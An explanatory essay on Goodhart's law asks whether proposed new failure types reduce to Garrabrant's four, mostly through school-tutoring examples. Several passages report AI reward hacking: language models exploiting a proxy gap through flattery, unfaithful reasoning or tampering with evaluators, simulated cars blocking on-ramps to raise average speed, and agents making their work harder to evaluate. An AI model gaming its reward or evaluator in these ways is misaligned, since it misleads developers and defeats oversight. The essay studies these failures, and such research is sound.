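# Do the proposed extra types of Goodhart failure reduce to the original four?

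## What are the four types of Goodhart failure?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people or machines optimise for it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 conference paper on British monetary policy that an observed statistical regularity tends "to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the paper in 1976, identifies it as the first reference to the law. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

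A measure that is used as a target can fail for different reasons. For example, it may have been slightly inaccurate all along, or people may have started to cheat. In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, an AI safety researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted these reasons into four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) then gave the types simple mathematical models and divided three of them into subtypes. Researchers still use the scheme. For example, *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites it alongside later mathematical work on AI systems that raise their scores without doing what their designers wanted.

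Other writers have since proposed more types, such as tampering with the measuring instrument and predictions that change the behaviour they predict. Whether these are new types or special cases of the original four depends on exactly how one defines the four.

### The formal setting

Manheim and Garrabrant start with a system that can be in any state s from a set S. Each state has two numbers attached, a goal value G(s), which measures how much the optimiser wants that state, and a metric value M(s). The optimiser, which they call the regulator, knows too little to act on G(s) directly, so it uses M(s) as a proxy. In the basic case, the regulator picks a threshold c and keeps only the states where M(s) ≥ c. Raising c means optimising harder. Manheim and Garrabrant say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between the goal and the proxy collapse.

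For example, a school district might want its pupils to read well and judge tutoring programmes by the pupils' average score on a standard reading test. The state s covers everything relevant about a programme, including its tutors, lessons and hours, and what its pupils can do. G(s) is the pupils' reading ability and M(s) is their average test score. The district is the regulator, and it fits the formal setting if it looks at fifty programmes and renews those that score c or better.

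In *Should Districts Pay Vendors Based on Student Outcomes?*, Klein (2026) reported that some districts have recently gone further and tied at least part of vendors' pay to results such as academic progress. In Ector County, Texas, according to the education think tank FutureEd, two tutoring companies earn a base fee of $25 for each completed session with a pupil. The fee rises to $27.50 if the pupil's test results improve by more than a year's normal growth, and a company loses money if a pupil slips back. Some evidence suggests that services bought this way can help. The trade publication K-12 Dive described a study by the research organisation WestEd in which literacy tutoring in one district made pupils substantially more likely to reach typical reading-growth targets. A growth target is itself a metric, though, so the result is direct evidence about M and only indirect evidence about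 G.

### Regressional Goodhart

No reading test measures ability exactly. Pupils guess well or badly, and a passage may happen to be about something they already know. The simplest model writes the score as

M = G + noise,

where the noise follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. A district that picks the highest-scoring programmes picks partly for ability and partly for luck. In general, selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal, and that is regressional Goodhart.

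Suppose G and the noise are independent, and each is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a programme has M = 4, its goal value and noise add up to 4. The two have the same distribution, so each contributes half on average, and the expected goal value is 2. More generally, the expected goal value is M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)). If the noise had three times the variance of G, a programme with M = 4 would have an expected goal value of 1.

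The district will be disappointed by the programme it picks, but the higher score is still the better bet, because a programme with M = 2 has an expected goal value of 1. Garrabrant described this type as by far the most benign of the four and the hardest to avoid, because it appears whenever the proxy and the goal are not exactly the same.

In this model, the correlation between G and M is 0.71 across all programmes, but only about 0.27 among those that score above 4, roughly one programme in 430. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, proved that when the goal and the noise are both normally distributed, this correlation tends to zero as the threshold rises, even if the goal and the noise are related. The expected goal value meanwhile grows without limit, provided the goal varies more than the noise. They call this combination benign Goodhart.

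The effect is this mild only because the noise is normal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang solved the same equation for other kinds of noise. If the goal is bounded and the noise is exponentially distributed, the expected goal value rises at first and then stays flat as the threshold increases. If the noise has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly rare, an extreme score is far more likely to come from an enormous error than from an excellent programme. When that tail is thicker than the goal's, M and G become negatively correlated among the top scorers, and harder optimisation does harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with heavy-tailed noise, even a proxy that correlates with the goal at 0.99 may become counter-productive once the regulator keeps fewer than the top 14% of options. These cases still fit the verbal definition of regressional Goodhart, because they involve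 only selection for noise, so the type is broader than its simplest model and can include harmful cases.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that a regulator cannot avoid the regressional effect, whichever measure it chooses. The gap between M and G does remain, but a regulator that understands the noise can correct its expectations. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, recommends a Bayes estimate, which uses prior knowledge of G to work out its most likely value for a given score.

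Sometimes this improves the choice as well as the forecast. In their example, the goal has a variance of 1, and the metric equals the goal plus or minus 10, with even odds. A score of 9 almost certainly comes from a goal value of −1, because the alternative, 19, is extremely unlikely. Similarly, a score of −8 almost certainly comes from a goal value of 2. A simple threshold on the metric would keep the worse option and discard the better one, while the Bayes estimate ranks them correctly. However, such estimates are often too hard to compute, and they depend on their assumptions being accurate.

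### Extremal Goodhart

Regressional Goodhart can happen even when the relationship between score and ability is the same everywhere. In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system into states where the relationship the regulator observed no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen.

Their first subtype is model insufficiency, where the regulator has learned a simplified version of the true relationship that is good enough in the range it has seen. Their equation is M = G(s) + G′(s), where G′(s) is the error from simplifying. Unlike noise, this error depends systematically on the state. Suppose the district has mostly seen programmes with average scores between 40 and 70, and has concluded that each extra point means the same extra amount of reading ability. If the true relationship is a curve that flattens out, a straight line fits well enough between 40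 and 70 but badly overstates what pupils can do at 95. The same thing happens in machine learning when a modeller leaves out higher-order polynomial terms because they are small in the observed data, and selection then moves towards the region where they are large.

The second is a change in regime. Here the regulator may have learned the correct relationship for the observed range, but a different one applies beyond some point a:

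G = M + x where M ≤ a, and G = M + y where M > a.

Suppose the reading test is adaptive, and pupils who do well enough move on to questions about literary terms. Let a be 80, x be 0 and y be −20. A programme scoring 75 then has a goal value of 75, while one scoring 85 has a goal value of 65. The district could not have predicted this from any amount of data on programmes scoring below 80. In the paper's own examples, an instrument may read too low once the wind exceeds its design range, or the relationship between height and wind speed may change above a certain layer of the atmosphere.

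Garrabrant's original illustration shows that the relationship between M and G can change sharply with little warning. M and G are two correlated normal variables, restricted to points inside a large circle around the origin. If both have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the circle has a radius of 5, the circle excludes only about two points in ten thousand, so an ordinary sample would show a strong and apparently dependable correlation.

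As a search selects for higher M, the expected G at first rises too, at 0.8 times M. That line meets the circle at about M = 3.9 and G = 3.1. Beyond that point, the circle limits how high G can be. G can be at most 1 when M = 4.9, and at most 0.32 when M = 4.99. The highest possible M is 5, where G is zero, so an exhaustive search finds a programme that is no better than average, even though a moderate search would have found a good one.

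### Causal Goodhart

So far the district has only chosen among programmes that already exist. Manheim and Garrabrant call this selection, and contrast it with intervention, where the regulator acts on the world to change the metric. Intervention adds a type of failure that depends on what causes what. The everyday version is mistaking correlation for causation. Demski and Garrabrant point out that people carry umbrellas when it rains, but carrying one will not make it rain. The 2018 paper distinguishes three places where a regulator might intervene.

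One is a shared cause of both the goal and the metric. Let X be the time that pupils spend reading at home, and suppose it raises both their ability and their test scores. Ability equals X plus one independent factor, the score equals X plus another, and X and both factors each have a variance of 1. Ability and score then have a correlation of 0.5. If the district makes every pupil read for the same long stretch each day, X no longer varies and the correlation drops to zero. The pupils probably read better than before, but the district can no longer use the score to tell who reads well, so further selection on the score achieves nothing. The paper makes the same point with a teacher who trains general test-taking skills, which is likely to make scores on two different tests correlate less.

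A second place is an intermediary, something on the causal path from the goal to the metric. Good readers get through the passages faster, so they answer more questions before time runs out and score higher. The district could coach every pupil to answer every question, guessing if necessary. Scores would go up, but the number of questions answered would no longer reflect how well a pupil reads, and reading ability might not change at all. In the paper's idealised model, the intermediary is the only link between the goal and the metric, so fixing it at a set value makes them independent.

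The third is the metric itself. In metric manipulation, the regulator sets M to some value and leaves everything else alone. The paper's example is a teacher who changes test scores. According to a footnote, this counts as causal Goodhart only if the teacher is the regulator. If the teacher is a separate party with separate aims, the case is adversarial.

Causal Goodhart can occur even when a regulator understands the causes involved. A regulator that builds windmills where the wind is strong may understand the wind fully, but enough windmills will still slow it down and spoil the original relationship. The authors say that in practice these failures come from either misunderstanding the causes or a lack of foresight.

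A regulator can also be wrong about the causes without producing a causal failure, as long as it only selects. Suppose that help from parents also raises test scores and the district has overlooked it. If the effect of parental help has the same distribution as the noise the district already expected, the result is just a worse regressional effect. If it has a different distribution, the result is model insufficiency, and if it is nonlinear, "Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" classes it as a change in regime. A mistaken belief about causes is therefore not enough to class a new failure as causal, because that depends on what the regulator does.

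### Adversarial Goodhart

The last type, adversarial Goodhart, occurs when an agent causes the collapse. An agent is someone other than the regulator who has goals of their own. In the tutoring case, the obvious agent is the company that runs the programme. Garrabrant reasoned that optimising for a proxy gives others an incentive to link their own goals to that proxy, which breaks its link to the original goal. Manheim and Garrabrant divide the cases by whether the regulator has tried to steer the agent with incentives.

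If it has not, they speak of adversarial misalignment. The agent knows which metric the regulator will use and does its own selecting first. They connect this to Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, which holds that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. The model has four parts, since each side has a goal and a metric:

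M_R = G_R + X, and M_A = G_A · X.

The subscript R marks the regulator, here the district, and A marks the agent, here the company. G_A is the company's profit, and X is whatever else goes into the regulator's score, in this case how closely the lessons imitate the format of the test. The company first looks through the programmes it could offer and puts forward those where G_A · X is high, so among the programmes on offer, close imitation of the test goes together with high profit. The district then picks the programmes with the best scores, which favours high X and therefore high profit for the company.

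This is hard to spot because, if X is normal with a mean of zero and unrelated to profit, G_A and M_A are correlated only among the programmes the district selects, not across the full set of possible programmes.

The other branch covers incentives. In the model, the regulator changes what the agent wants by adding its own metric to the agent's original goal:

G_A (after) = G_A (before) + M_R.

The Ector County contract nearly fits this formula, because the company already wants to earn money and its fee varies with the test results. The authors call the resulting failures "cobra effects," after a story from colonial India. In the story, British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and the number of snakes grew. The authors keep the name, though they consider the history doubtful.

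In a normal cobra effect, the agent intervenes by changing some cause of the metric, Y, where Y is a cause that the regulator had not noticed or that had never varied before. Before the contract, perhaps no tutor had drilled pupils on old test papers, so familiarity with old papers played no part in the differences between programmes. Once pay depends on scores, the company drills everyone. The paper describes this as a form of causal Goodhart through metric manipulation, carried out by the agent, and adds that an agent can equally act through a shared cause or an intermediary.

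In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent responds to the new incentive only by selecting, and its selection makes a regressional effect worse or produces an extremal one. For example, a tutoring company that earns more when scores grow, and can choose its pupils, might accept children whose last score was unluckily low. Many of those scores would recover by the next test without any tutoring. The growth figures would then be a much worse measure of the company's tutoring, even though nobody had interfered with the test or the children.

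### Telling the types apart

Garrabrant supplied two tests, each of which works by changing one thing and seeing whether the failure goes away.

Causal failures disappear if one samples instead of intervening. In the earlier example, the district coached pupils to answer every question, which made their scores a worse measure of reading ability. If it had instead looked for uncoached pupils who finished the test with high scores, it would have found good readers, because without coaching mostly good readers finish. The failure was causal because it depended on the coaching.

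Extremal failures vanish if the goal and the metric follow a joint normal distribution with nothing cut off, but regressional failures remain. In the example with the circle, no permitted point at M = 4.99 had a goal value above 0.32. Without the circle, the expected goal value at that score is about 4.0. The remaining gap between 4.0 and 4.99 is regressional.

The first test is more practical than the second. A district could stop coaching and go back to choosing among existing programmes, but it cannot replace the true distribution of reading ability with a tidier one, so the second test is easier to apply to models than to actual cases. Garrabrant gave no similar test for the adversarial type, but the definition suggests removing the agent and checking whether the proxy still fails. As Garrabrant noted, extremal failures can happen without an adversary, although an adversary may find it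 easier to manipulate a few extreme states than all of them.

The four types are not mutually exclusive. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the types often occur together, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which applied the scheme to language models, treats the causal type as a generalisation of the regressional one.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the types tend to appear in a rough order as optimisation becomes more powerful: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. A district that sees only mild disappointment at a low threshold therefore cannot infer much about what would happen at a higher one.

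### What the authors claimed, and what their notation fixes

Garrabrant wrote in 2017 that there are "(at least) four" mechanisms by which proxies break under optimisation. Manheim and Garrabrant quoted the phrase in 2018, and Demski and Garrabrant used it again in 2019. None of them argued that the list is complete. Manheim and Garrabrant present their 2018 paper as an attempt to categorise a class of simple statistical misalignments, and they warn that their categories do not match what Goodhart and Campbell originally discussed, because neither defined their terms formally. Finding a fifth type would not refute anything in these sources, but it would matter to people who use the four as a complete checklist.

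The notation is more restrictive than the claim. G and M each assign one number to each state, although according to a footnote, using several metrics leads to similar dynamics. Neither function has a time index. The only goal that changes in any of the models is the agent's, which differs before and after the regulator offers an incentive. The regulator's goal and metric stay fixed. So if two tutoring programmes are in exactly the same state, one this year and the other ten years from now, they must receive the same score, and the district must value them equally.

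## What would show that a proposed type is only a special case?

The claim that a proposed type of Goodhart failure "reduces to" one of the original four could mean any of four things. Manheim and Garrabrant do not separate these meanings, so the following division is a working tool rather than an established classification.

1. Wording: does the case fall under the verbal definition of an existing type?
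2. Model: does the mathematical model of that type produce the failure?
3. Remedy: do the measures that work against that type work here too?
4. Scope: is it a Goodhart effect at all?

### A case with mixed answers

Suppose a state education department compares ten thousand tutoring programmes by their reported scores, M. Reading ability, G, is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For 999 programmes in a thousand, M equals G. For the other one, a clerk has mistyped the score, with an error equally likely to be anything between −10 and 10. The correlation between M and G is about 0.98, so the score looks like an excellent proxy.

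A programme with a reported score of 3 has an expected goal value of 2.97. The expected value peaks at about 3.3, when the reported score is 3.6. It then falls to 2.9 at a score of 4 and 0.14 at a score of 5, because true scores of 5 are so rare that almost every reported 5 is a typing mistake. Two or three of the ten thousand programmes will probably have reported scores above 5, and if the department picks the highest, it will probably get a roughly average programme.

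This fits the wording of regressional Goodhart, since the department has selected for the difference between the proxy and the goal. But the simple model of that type does not produce it, because with independent normal noise a higher score always means a higher expected goal value. Garrabrant's advice for regressional cases, to keep choosing the option with the largest proxy value, is the worst thing to do here. His advice for extremal cases, to choose a high value but not one far outside the familiar range, works much better. A Bayes estimate would also work if the department knew about the clerk. The correlation between proxy and goal falls from 0.98 to about −0.2 among programmes scoring above 4, so selection has destroyed the relationship and the case is a Goodhart effect.

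Anyone who asked only about the wording would class this as a familiar type and then give the department the wrong advice.

### Covering a case and explaining it

Philosophers of science have a similar problem when they ask whether one theory reduces to another, as thermodynamics supposedly does to statistical mechanics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, the modern debate began with Ernest Nagel, who held that a theory reduces to another if its laws follow logically from the other's laws together with "bridge laws" that connect the two vocabularies. By this test alone, every theory would reduce to itself and to any inconsistent theory, because everything follows from a contradiction. Nagel therefore added conditions that are not purely logical. The bridge laws should be well established and not arbitrarily chosen, and the more basic theory should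 suggest ways to extend or correct the other one.

John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim instead required the more basic theory to explain every observation the other theory explains and to be at least as well systematised, meaning that any extra complexity must add enough explanatory power to justify it. Without the second condition, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism* points out, one could add the other theory's observations to the basic theory and call the result a reduction. The equivalent for Goodhart's law would be to stretch the definition of, say, causal Goodhart until it included the new case.

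A reliable law connecting two things may not be enough to reduce one to the other. In metals, the ratio of thermal to electrical conductivity is proportional to temperature, so one can calculate either conductivity from the other. Nobody concludes that the theory of heat conduction reduces to the theory of electrical conduction, because the atomic structure of metals explains both. Similarly, two kinds of metric failure might always occur together without either being a special case of the other.

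Philosophers of mind also distinguish between reducing individual events and reducing a whole kind. Every pain might be a physical event, but pain in general would not be one physical kind if humans and octopuses are in different physical states when they feel it. The same could be true of "score inflation" as a proposed type of Goodhart failure. One instance might come from lucky guesses, another from coaching by the district and a third from cheating by a tutoring company. Each would belong to one of the original four types, but score inflation as a whole would not be a special case of any one of them.

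### Did optimisation cause the failure?

The scope question came up in a comment exchange about sugar on Garrabrant's 2017 post. Garrabrant had used sugar as an example of extremal Goodhart because humans evolved to like it when it was scarce and correlated with nutrition and survival, but then sought out so much of it that they became less healthy. One commenter objected that sugar had been a signal of calories, and that our ancestors would have benefited from Twinkies. The commenter thought humans had evolved an open-ended preference for something that eventually becomes harmful, and that nobody had hacked the signal.

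Garrabrant answered that this was why the example was correct. Humans had "learned" from a training set containing little sugar that sugar was good, and the proxy stopped working once they became better at getting sugar. The commenter still did not think that extrapolating beyond one's data was Goodharting, and reserved the term for cases where either the signal or the thing of value stays within the familiar range but the two diverge, as when artificial sweeteners break the link between sweetness and calories.

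Garrabrant agreed that a mismatch between the training data and the environment is not always a Goodhart failure. It is one if the environment differs from the training data because the proxy is large, and the proxy is large because someone is optimising for it. In that case, Garrabrant wrote, "the optimization causes the failure of the proxy".

Suppose a publisher calibrated the district's reading test on native English speakers, and many families who speak other languages then move to the area. The score becomes a worse guide to reading ability, but optimisation did not cause this, so it is not a Goodhart effect. If the district instead raises its threshold to scores at which the test no longer measures reading well, the district has caused the failure. The commenter's narrower view would also exclude some of these threshold cases, those where score and ability both move beyond anything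 the district has observed. Garrabrant's condition is closer to the 2018 definition, which requires optimisation to cause the collapse but does not restrict where the collapse happens.

Part of the disagreement was about the goal. The commenter thought of sweetness as a proxy for calories, while Garrabrant thought of sugar as a proxy for what is good for the person eating it. Sugar remained a good proxy for calories but stopped being a good one for health. One therefore has to specify G and M before asking whether a proposed type meets the scope condition.

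The scope question also casts doubt on one of the original four types. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to Garrabrant's post, argues that regressional Goodhart is not Goodhart at all. Height is an imperfect guide to basketball ability, but if seven-foot players are still better on average than players who are six foot three, height has not become a worse measure among the tallest players. The response favors counting only failures that go beyond the unavoidable error of an imperfect correlation.

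It does acknowledge that the correlation coefficient usually falls when the range is restricted. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect by the collapse of a statistical relationship, so that fall is enough to count as one under their definition. Normally distributed noise therefore fits the wording, model and remedies of regressional Goodhart, and the only dispute is whether it meets the scope condition. The clerk's typing errors clearly meet that condition, and they fit the wording but not the model.

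### Enlarging the state

In the 2018 notation, each state has exactly one score, which seems to exclude any metric that changes over time. But one can always rewrite such a metric as a fixed one. Let M_t(s) be the score that a programme in state s receives in year t. Now treat the pair (s, t) as the state, and define

M(s, t) = M_t(s).

M is a fixed function again, and two identical programmes ten years apart are in different states. Anything else that affects the score can also become part of the state, including the marking software, the pupils' knowledge of the scoring formula or the tutoring company's plans.

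This rewriting always succeeds, so we learn nothing about a particular case from its success. It can also make the relationship between M and G impossible to learn. The district learned how scores relate to ability by observing many programmes in similar states, but if the state includes the date, no state occurs twice.

Marcus Hutter, a researcher in reinforcement learning (the study of AI systems that learn from rewards), examined the extreme version, in which the state is the full history of what the system has observed and done. *Feature Markov Decision Processes* (Hutter, 2008) calls this "always sufficient but not very useful". *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) explains that it is not very useful because no history ever repeats, so a system cannot learn by counting how often things happen.

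The 2008 paper also proposed a way to decide how much to include. One adds the number of bits needed to record the sequence of states to the number needed to record the rewards once the states are known, and picks the description with the lowest total. In a small example, a fair coin lands on 0 or 1 at each step, and the reward depends on the last two tosses. For 1,000 steps, Hutter's formulas give these totals:

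| Tosses included in the state | Approximate total bits |
|---|---|
| None | 2,015 |
| Last two | 1,096 |
| Last three | 1,279 |
| Last five | 3,701 |

The third toss back has no effect on the reward, so including it only adds to the cost. By this measure, a state with five tosses is worse than one with none.

Adding time can still be worthwhile. *Online Reinforcement Learning for Periodic MDP* (2022) studies environments whose rules repeat every N steps. Adding the position in the cycle to the state makes the rules fixed, and the same combination of state and position can recur. For example, suppose pupils of the same ability always score lower in September than in June because they are out of practice after the summer holidays. A district that adds the month to the state can use past years to predict next September's scores. If it adds the full date instead, it can only record each September's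 scores afterwards, unless it also has a rule that connects one year with the next, in which case that rule explains the scores.

### The equation that always holds

Manheim and Garrabrant's equation for model insufficiency, or oversimplification, is M = G + G′. It holds for any goal G and any metric M if one defines G′ as M − G. The district could rank programmes by random numbers, and each programme's G′ would be its random number minus its reading ability. It could also use M = −G, which ranks the worst programmes first, and G′ would be −2G. Both metrics satisfy the equation, but neither is a simplified model of reading ability that broke down under selection.

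Results derived from this equation depend on further assumptions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang define the discrepancy as M − G, but most of their theorems also assume that it is independent of the goal and has a particular kind of tail. When they drop independence, they construct a case where the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance at every goal value, yet optimisation drives the expected goal value towards minus infinity. This happens because the largest discrepancies are most common where the goal value is lowest. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), on the limits of optimising general-purpose AI, likewise finds that the result depends on whether the goal or the discrepancy has the heavier tail.

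Even with the goal and the metric fixed, G′ does not determine whether optimisation does harm. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two good things, x and y, such as happiness and beauty. The true goal is x + y, but the optimiser maximises only x, so G′ = −y. Limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20, and neither x nor y can be negative. Maximising x leads to y = 0 and x of about 4.25, so the goal value is also about 4.25. This is a loss for someone who started at x = y = 3, with a goal value of 6, but a small gain for someone who started at x = y = 2, with a goal value of 4.

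*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) surveys AI systems that earn high rewards without doing what their developers want, and it relies on a similar idea. It defines a "proxy gap" between the reward used in training and the developers' true objective, and treats excessive length, flattery, unfaithful reasoning and tampering with the evaluator as different ways to exploit that gap. The survey also requires that optimisation make the true outcome worse, so these failures meet the scope condition. But the shared description does not show whether the same remedy would work for all of them. A penalty for long answers, for example, would not stop a system from tampering with its evaluator.

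### What restores the content

Unlike the equation, the verbal definition of model insufficiency requires that the relationship the regulator learned be "approximately accurate in the initial region" and that selection then move the system away from where it is accurate. In symbols, if S₀ is the set of states that the regulator first observed, G′(s) must be small for states in S₀ and become important among the states that pass the threshold M(s) ≥ c. If M and G use different units, one has to convert them to a common scale first.

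Some cases fail this requirement, so the claim isn't trivial. A random ranking and M = −G both fail because neither was ever accurate in S₀. To check a proposed case, the district would need evidence about both scores and reading ability from before it started selecting.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, built a similar requirement into a formal definition of reward hacking. They start with a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving such as typical human driving. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward in the situations the base policy leads to. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. They included the correlation requirement to rule out M = −G, because the negative of the true reward was never a reasonable proxy, even though optimising it makes things worse.

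They tested the definition in five simulated environments, including one where a few self-driving cars influence the flow of traffic. The true reward was the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy was average speed. Under human-like driving, higher speeds went with shorter commutes. Cars trained on speed alone blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,380. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same definition.

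A positive correlation is a weaker requirement than approximate accuracy. A proxy can meet it and still be wildly wrong in situations that the base policy rarely reaches, which is where problems usually start. The verdict also depends on the choice of base policy, since a reward could correlate with the goal under one policy and not under another. In one respect, though, Laidlaw and colleagues are stricter than Manheim and Garrabrant about what counts as a failure. A programme that turns out better than average but worse than its score suggested would be a regressional failure, but not reward hacking.

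### When a rewriting explains something

Suppose that after three years of selecting programmes by score, the district finds that scores have risen but reading ability has not. It could write M(s, t) = G(s) + G′(s, t), where G′(s, t) is whatever the gap turned out to be in year t. The equation would fit perfectly, but the district would have relabelled the failure without explaining it, because the equation would have fitted just as well if the gap had been twice as large or had never appeared.

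The district could instead propose that some programmes use old test papers, and that each hour of practice with them adds a fixed number of points without improving reading. It includes hours of practice in the state and estimates their effect from earlier years. It can predict that programmes with more practice will have larger gaps, and that a test with unfamiliar questions will remove them. If the gaps remain when pupils take the new test, the explanation was wrong.

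## Are the original four distinct from one another?

Anyone who rejects a proposed type as a special case of an older one should apply the same standard to the original four. The adversarial type is the first to look doubtful, because the original taxonomy explains it in terms of the other three.

### Reducing adversarial failures to the other types

Manheim and Garrabrant write that in adversarial cases other agents create Goodhart effects "following any of the earlier paradigms". An agent that knows the regulator's metric can push the system into an extremal region, worsen the ever-present regressional effect, or intervene on one of the causes. Cobra effects divide into the same three types. These three mechanisms are enough to explain how the score diverges from the goal in every adversarial case in the paper.

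*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) lists four ways that a single optimiser can fail: regressional inaccuracy, extremal model insufficiency, extremal regime change and causal model failure. The list still has four entries because it separates the two extremal subtypes and omits adversarial failure. In a December 2019 comment, Manheim said that all multi-agent failures are really single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or failures of coordination.

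A failure with several agents can happen without an opponent. Suppose three tutoring companies each give the same pupils two hours a week, and tutoring helps up to five hours a week but exhausts pupils beyond that. Each company sees only its own hours, and none could cross the limit alone, but together they reach six. One of Manheim's models has this structure. The failure is a change in regime, and it can happen even if all three companies want exactly what the district wants.

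The adversarial label therefore answers a different question from the other three. Regressional, extremal and causal describe how the relationship between M and G breaks, while adversarial describes who broke it. The tutoring examples can fill in both:

| How the relationship breaks | The district does it | A company does it |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | It renews a programme that was lucky | It enrols pupils whose last score was unluckily low |
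| Extremal | It raises its threshold past 80, where the test turns to literary terms | It offers only programmes that score above 80 |
| Causal | It coaches pupils to answer every question | It drills pupils on old test papers |

Adversarial Goodhart covers the whole right-hand column, so a teacher altering grades can count as either causal or adversarial Goodhart, depending on who the regulator is.

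### Why keep a separate adversarial type?

An accidental poisoning and a murder by poison may involve the same chemistry, but only the murder calls for a search for a culprit.

The district is in a similar position. Suppose a programme's score is the sum of three independent parts: the pupils' ability, luck, and how closely the lessons imitate the test's format. Each part is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so if a programme scores 3, the expected value of each part is 1. The imitation might be accidental, because some programmes happen to use a textbook from the test's publisher, or deliberate, because some companies studied the test. The correlation between ability and score is 0.58 in both cases, and the district could not tell them apart with any amount of data on ability and scores.

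They do respond differently to a remedy. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the 2017 post that introduced the four types, Garrabrant recommends correcting for regressional errors with a second proxy whose errors are independent of the first's. The district could pick programmes on the first test and then estimate their ability from another test in a different format. If the imitation was accidental, a programme that scored 3 on the first test has an expected score of 1 on the second, which matches its expected ability. But if the companies hear about the second test and prepare for it as thoroughly as they did for the first, the expected score is 2. Keeping the second test secret brings it back to 1. Secrecy is one of Garrabrant's remedies for adversarial failures, and it would not reduce errors caused by luck or an accidental choice of textbook.

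Garrabrant's other suggestion for adversarial cases is to choose a very simple proxy and optimise it so hard that adversaries have little control over the result. The advice for extremal cases is the opposite, to stop at a high but familiar value. For example, someone searching for a plan to reach Mars might receive one from an adversary that gets them there but also involves building a superintelligence that kills them. Searching only for the fastest plan might leave the adversary no room to add the superintelligence, but the fastest plan would probably involve acceleration that no human could survive. Garrabrant stresses that this approach isn't good, though it is the best available.

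Remedies for the other types also fail against opponents. A quantilizer picks at random from the highest-scoring options instead of always taking the top one. According to Manheim, methods like this can prevent accidental overoptimisation but do not defend against agents that exploit the optimiser. If companies have filled the top tenth of the list with programmes that imitate the test, picking at random from that tenth will not help much.

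To predict the effect of its announcement in the second test, the district has to know what the companies want and what they have heard. In the three causal models of the 2018 paper, only the regulator has goals. One could still call the district's case causal, since the announcement was an intervention that changed what the companies did.

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* also treats intent as important, describing the four types as separating benign drift from optimisation that seeks out the gap between proxy and goal. Yet it concludes, from this and later research, that the gap is a property of the proxy and not of the optimiser's intent. The two statements are compatible because a gap can exist before anyone looks for it, but an opponent will find it sooner and will look for another after the regulator has closed it.

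*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) offers a related distinction as a conjecture. In what it calls the Goodhart regime, an agent shifts its effort towards whatever the evaluation covers, and the evaluator can respond by covering more. In the Campbell regime, the agent also makes its work harder to evaluate, and a sufficiently capable agent may do this faster than the evaluator can improve. If so, better evaluation could be self-defeating. Both regimes are adversarial in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, because both involve an agent with its own interests. Any argument for keeping the adversarial type because it needs different remedies is therefore also an argument for splitting it in two.

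### Is the adversarial type too broad?

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* accepts adversarial Goodhart as a good category but calls it extremely broad compared with the others. It tries to divide the category by asking how someone could misdesign the incentives of an agent they rely on. Sometimes the incentives most reward an outcome the designer didn't want. In other cases the most rewarded outcome is fine, but the incentives on the way to it are wrong. The post's example is a tax of 10% on incomes up to some limit and 15% on the whole of any higher income. If the limit is $50,000, someone who earns $50,000 keeps $45,000, but someone who earns $51,000 keeps only $43,350. People near the limit have a reason to earn less, although a large enough raise would still leave them with more after tax.

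The post also considers agents that corrupt the information they report, such as executives who received bonuses for higher reported earnings and inflated the figures. A smoother tax schedule would fix the first problem, but auditors are needed to fix the misreporting.

Its two other objections concern the scheme as a whole. The first is that regressional failure is not really Goodhart's law. The post proposes either dropping the regressional type or broadening the law to cover any failure to optimise a goal through an imperfect proxy. Dropping the regressional type and also accepting Manheim's reduction of the adversarial type would leave only the extremal and causal types.

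The remaining objection is that the scheme defines its types in different terms, some statistically and another by reference to agents, which makes it hard to prove that the types exclude one another or cover every case. The critic had largely accepted this because no single formalism seemed able to capture Goodhart's law. In practice, the overlap does no harm if people give each case two labels, one for the mechanism and one for the actor, but it causes trouble if they have to choose only one.

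Manheim replied to this post in a 2019 comment, saying that the 2018 paper had already made clear that the adversarial type was less well understood than the others and needed further work. Manheim added that not all multi-agent failures come from relying on a badly motivated agent. Some are tragedies of the commons, in which everyone overuses a shared resource, and in others one agent directly corrupts another. Manheim also pointed to later writing that might clarify how the regressional type differs from the extremal one, but did not argue in the comment that the regressional type belongs under Goodhart's law.

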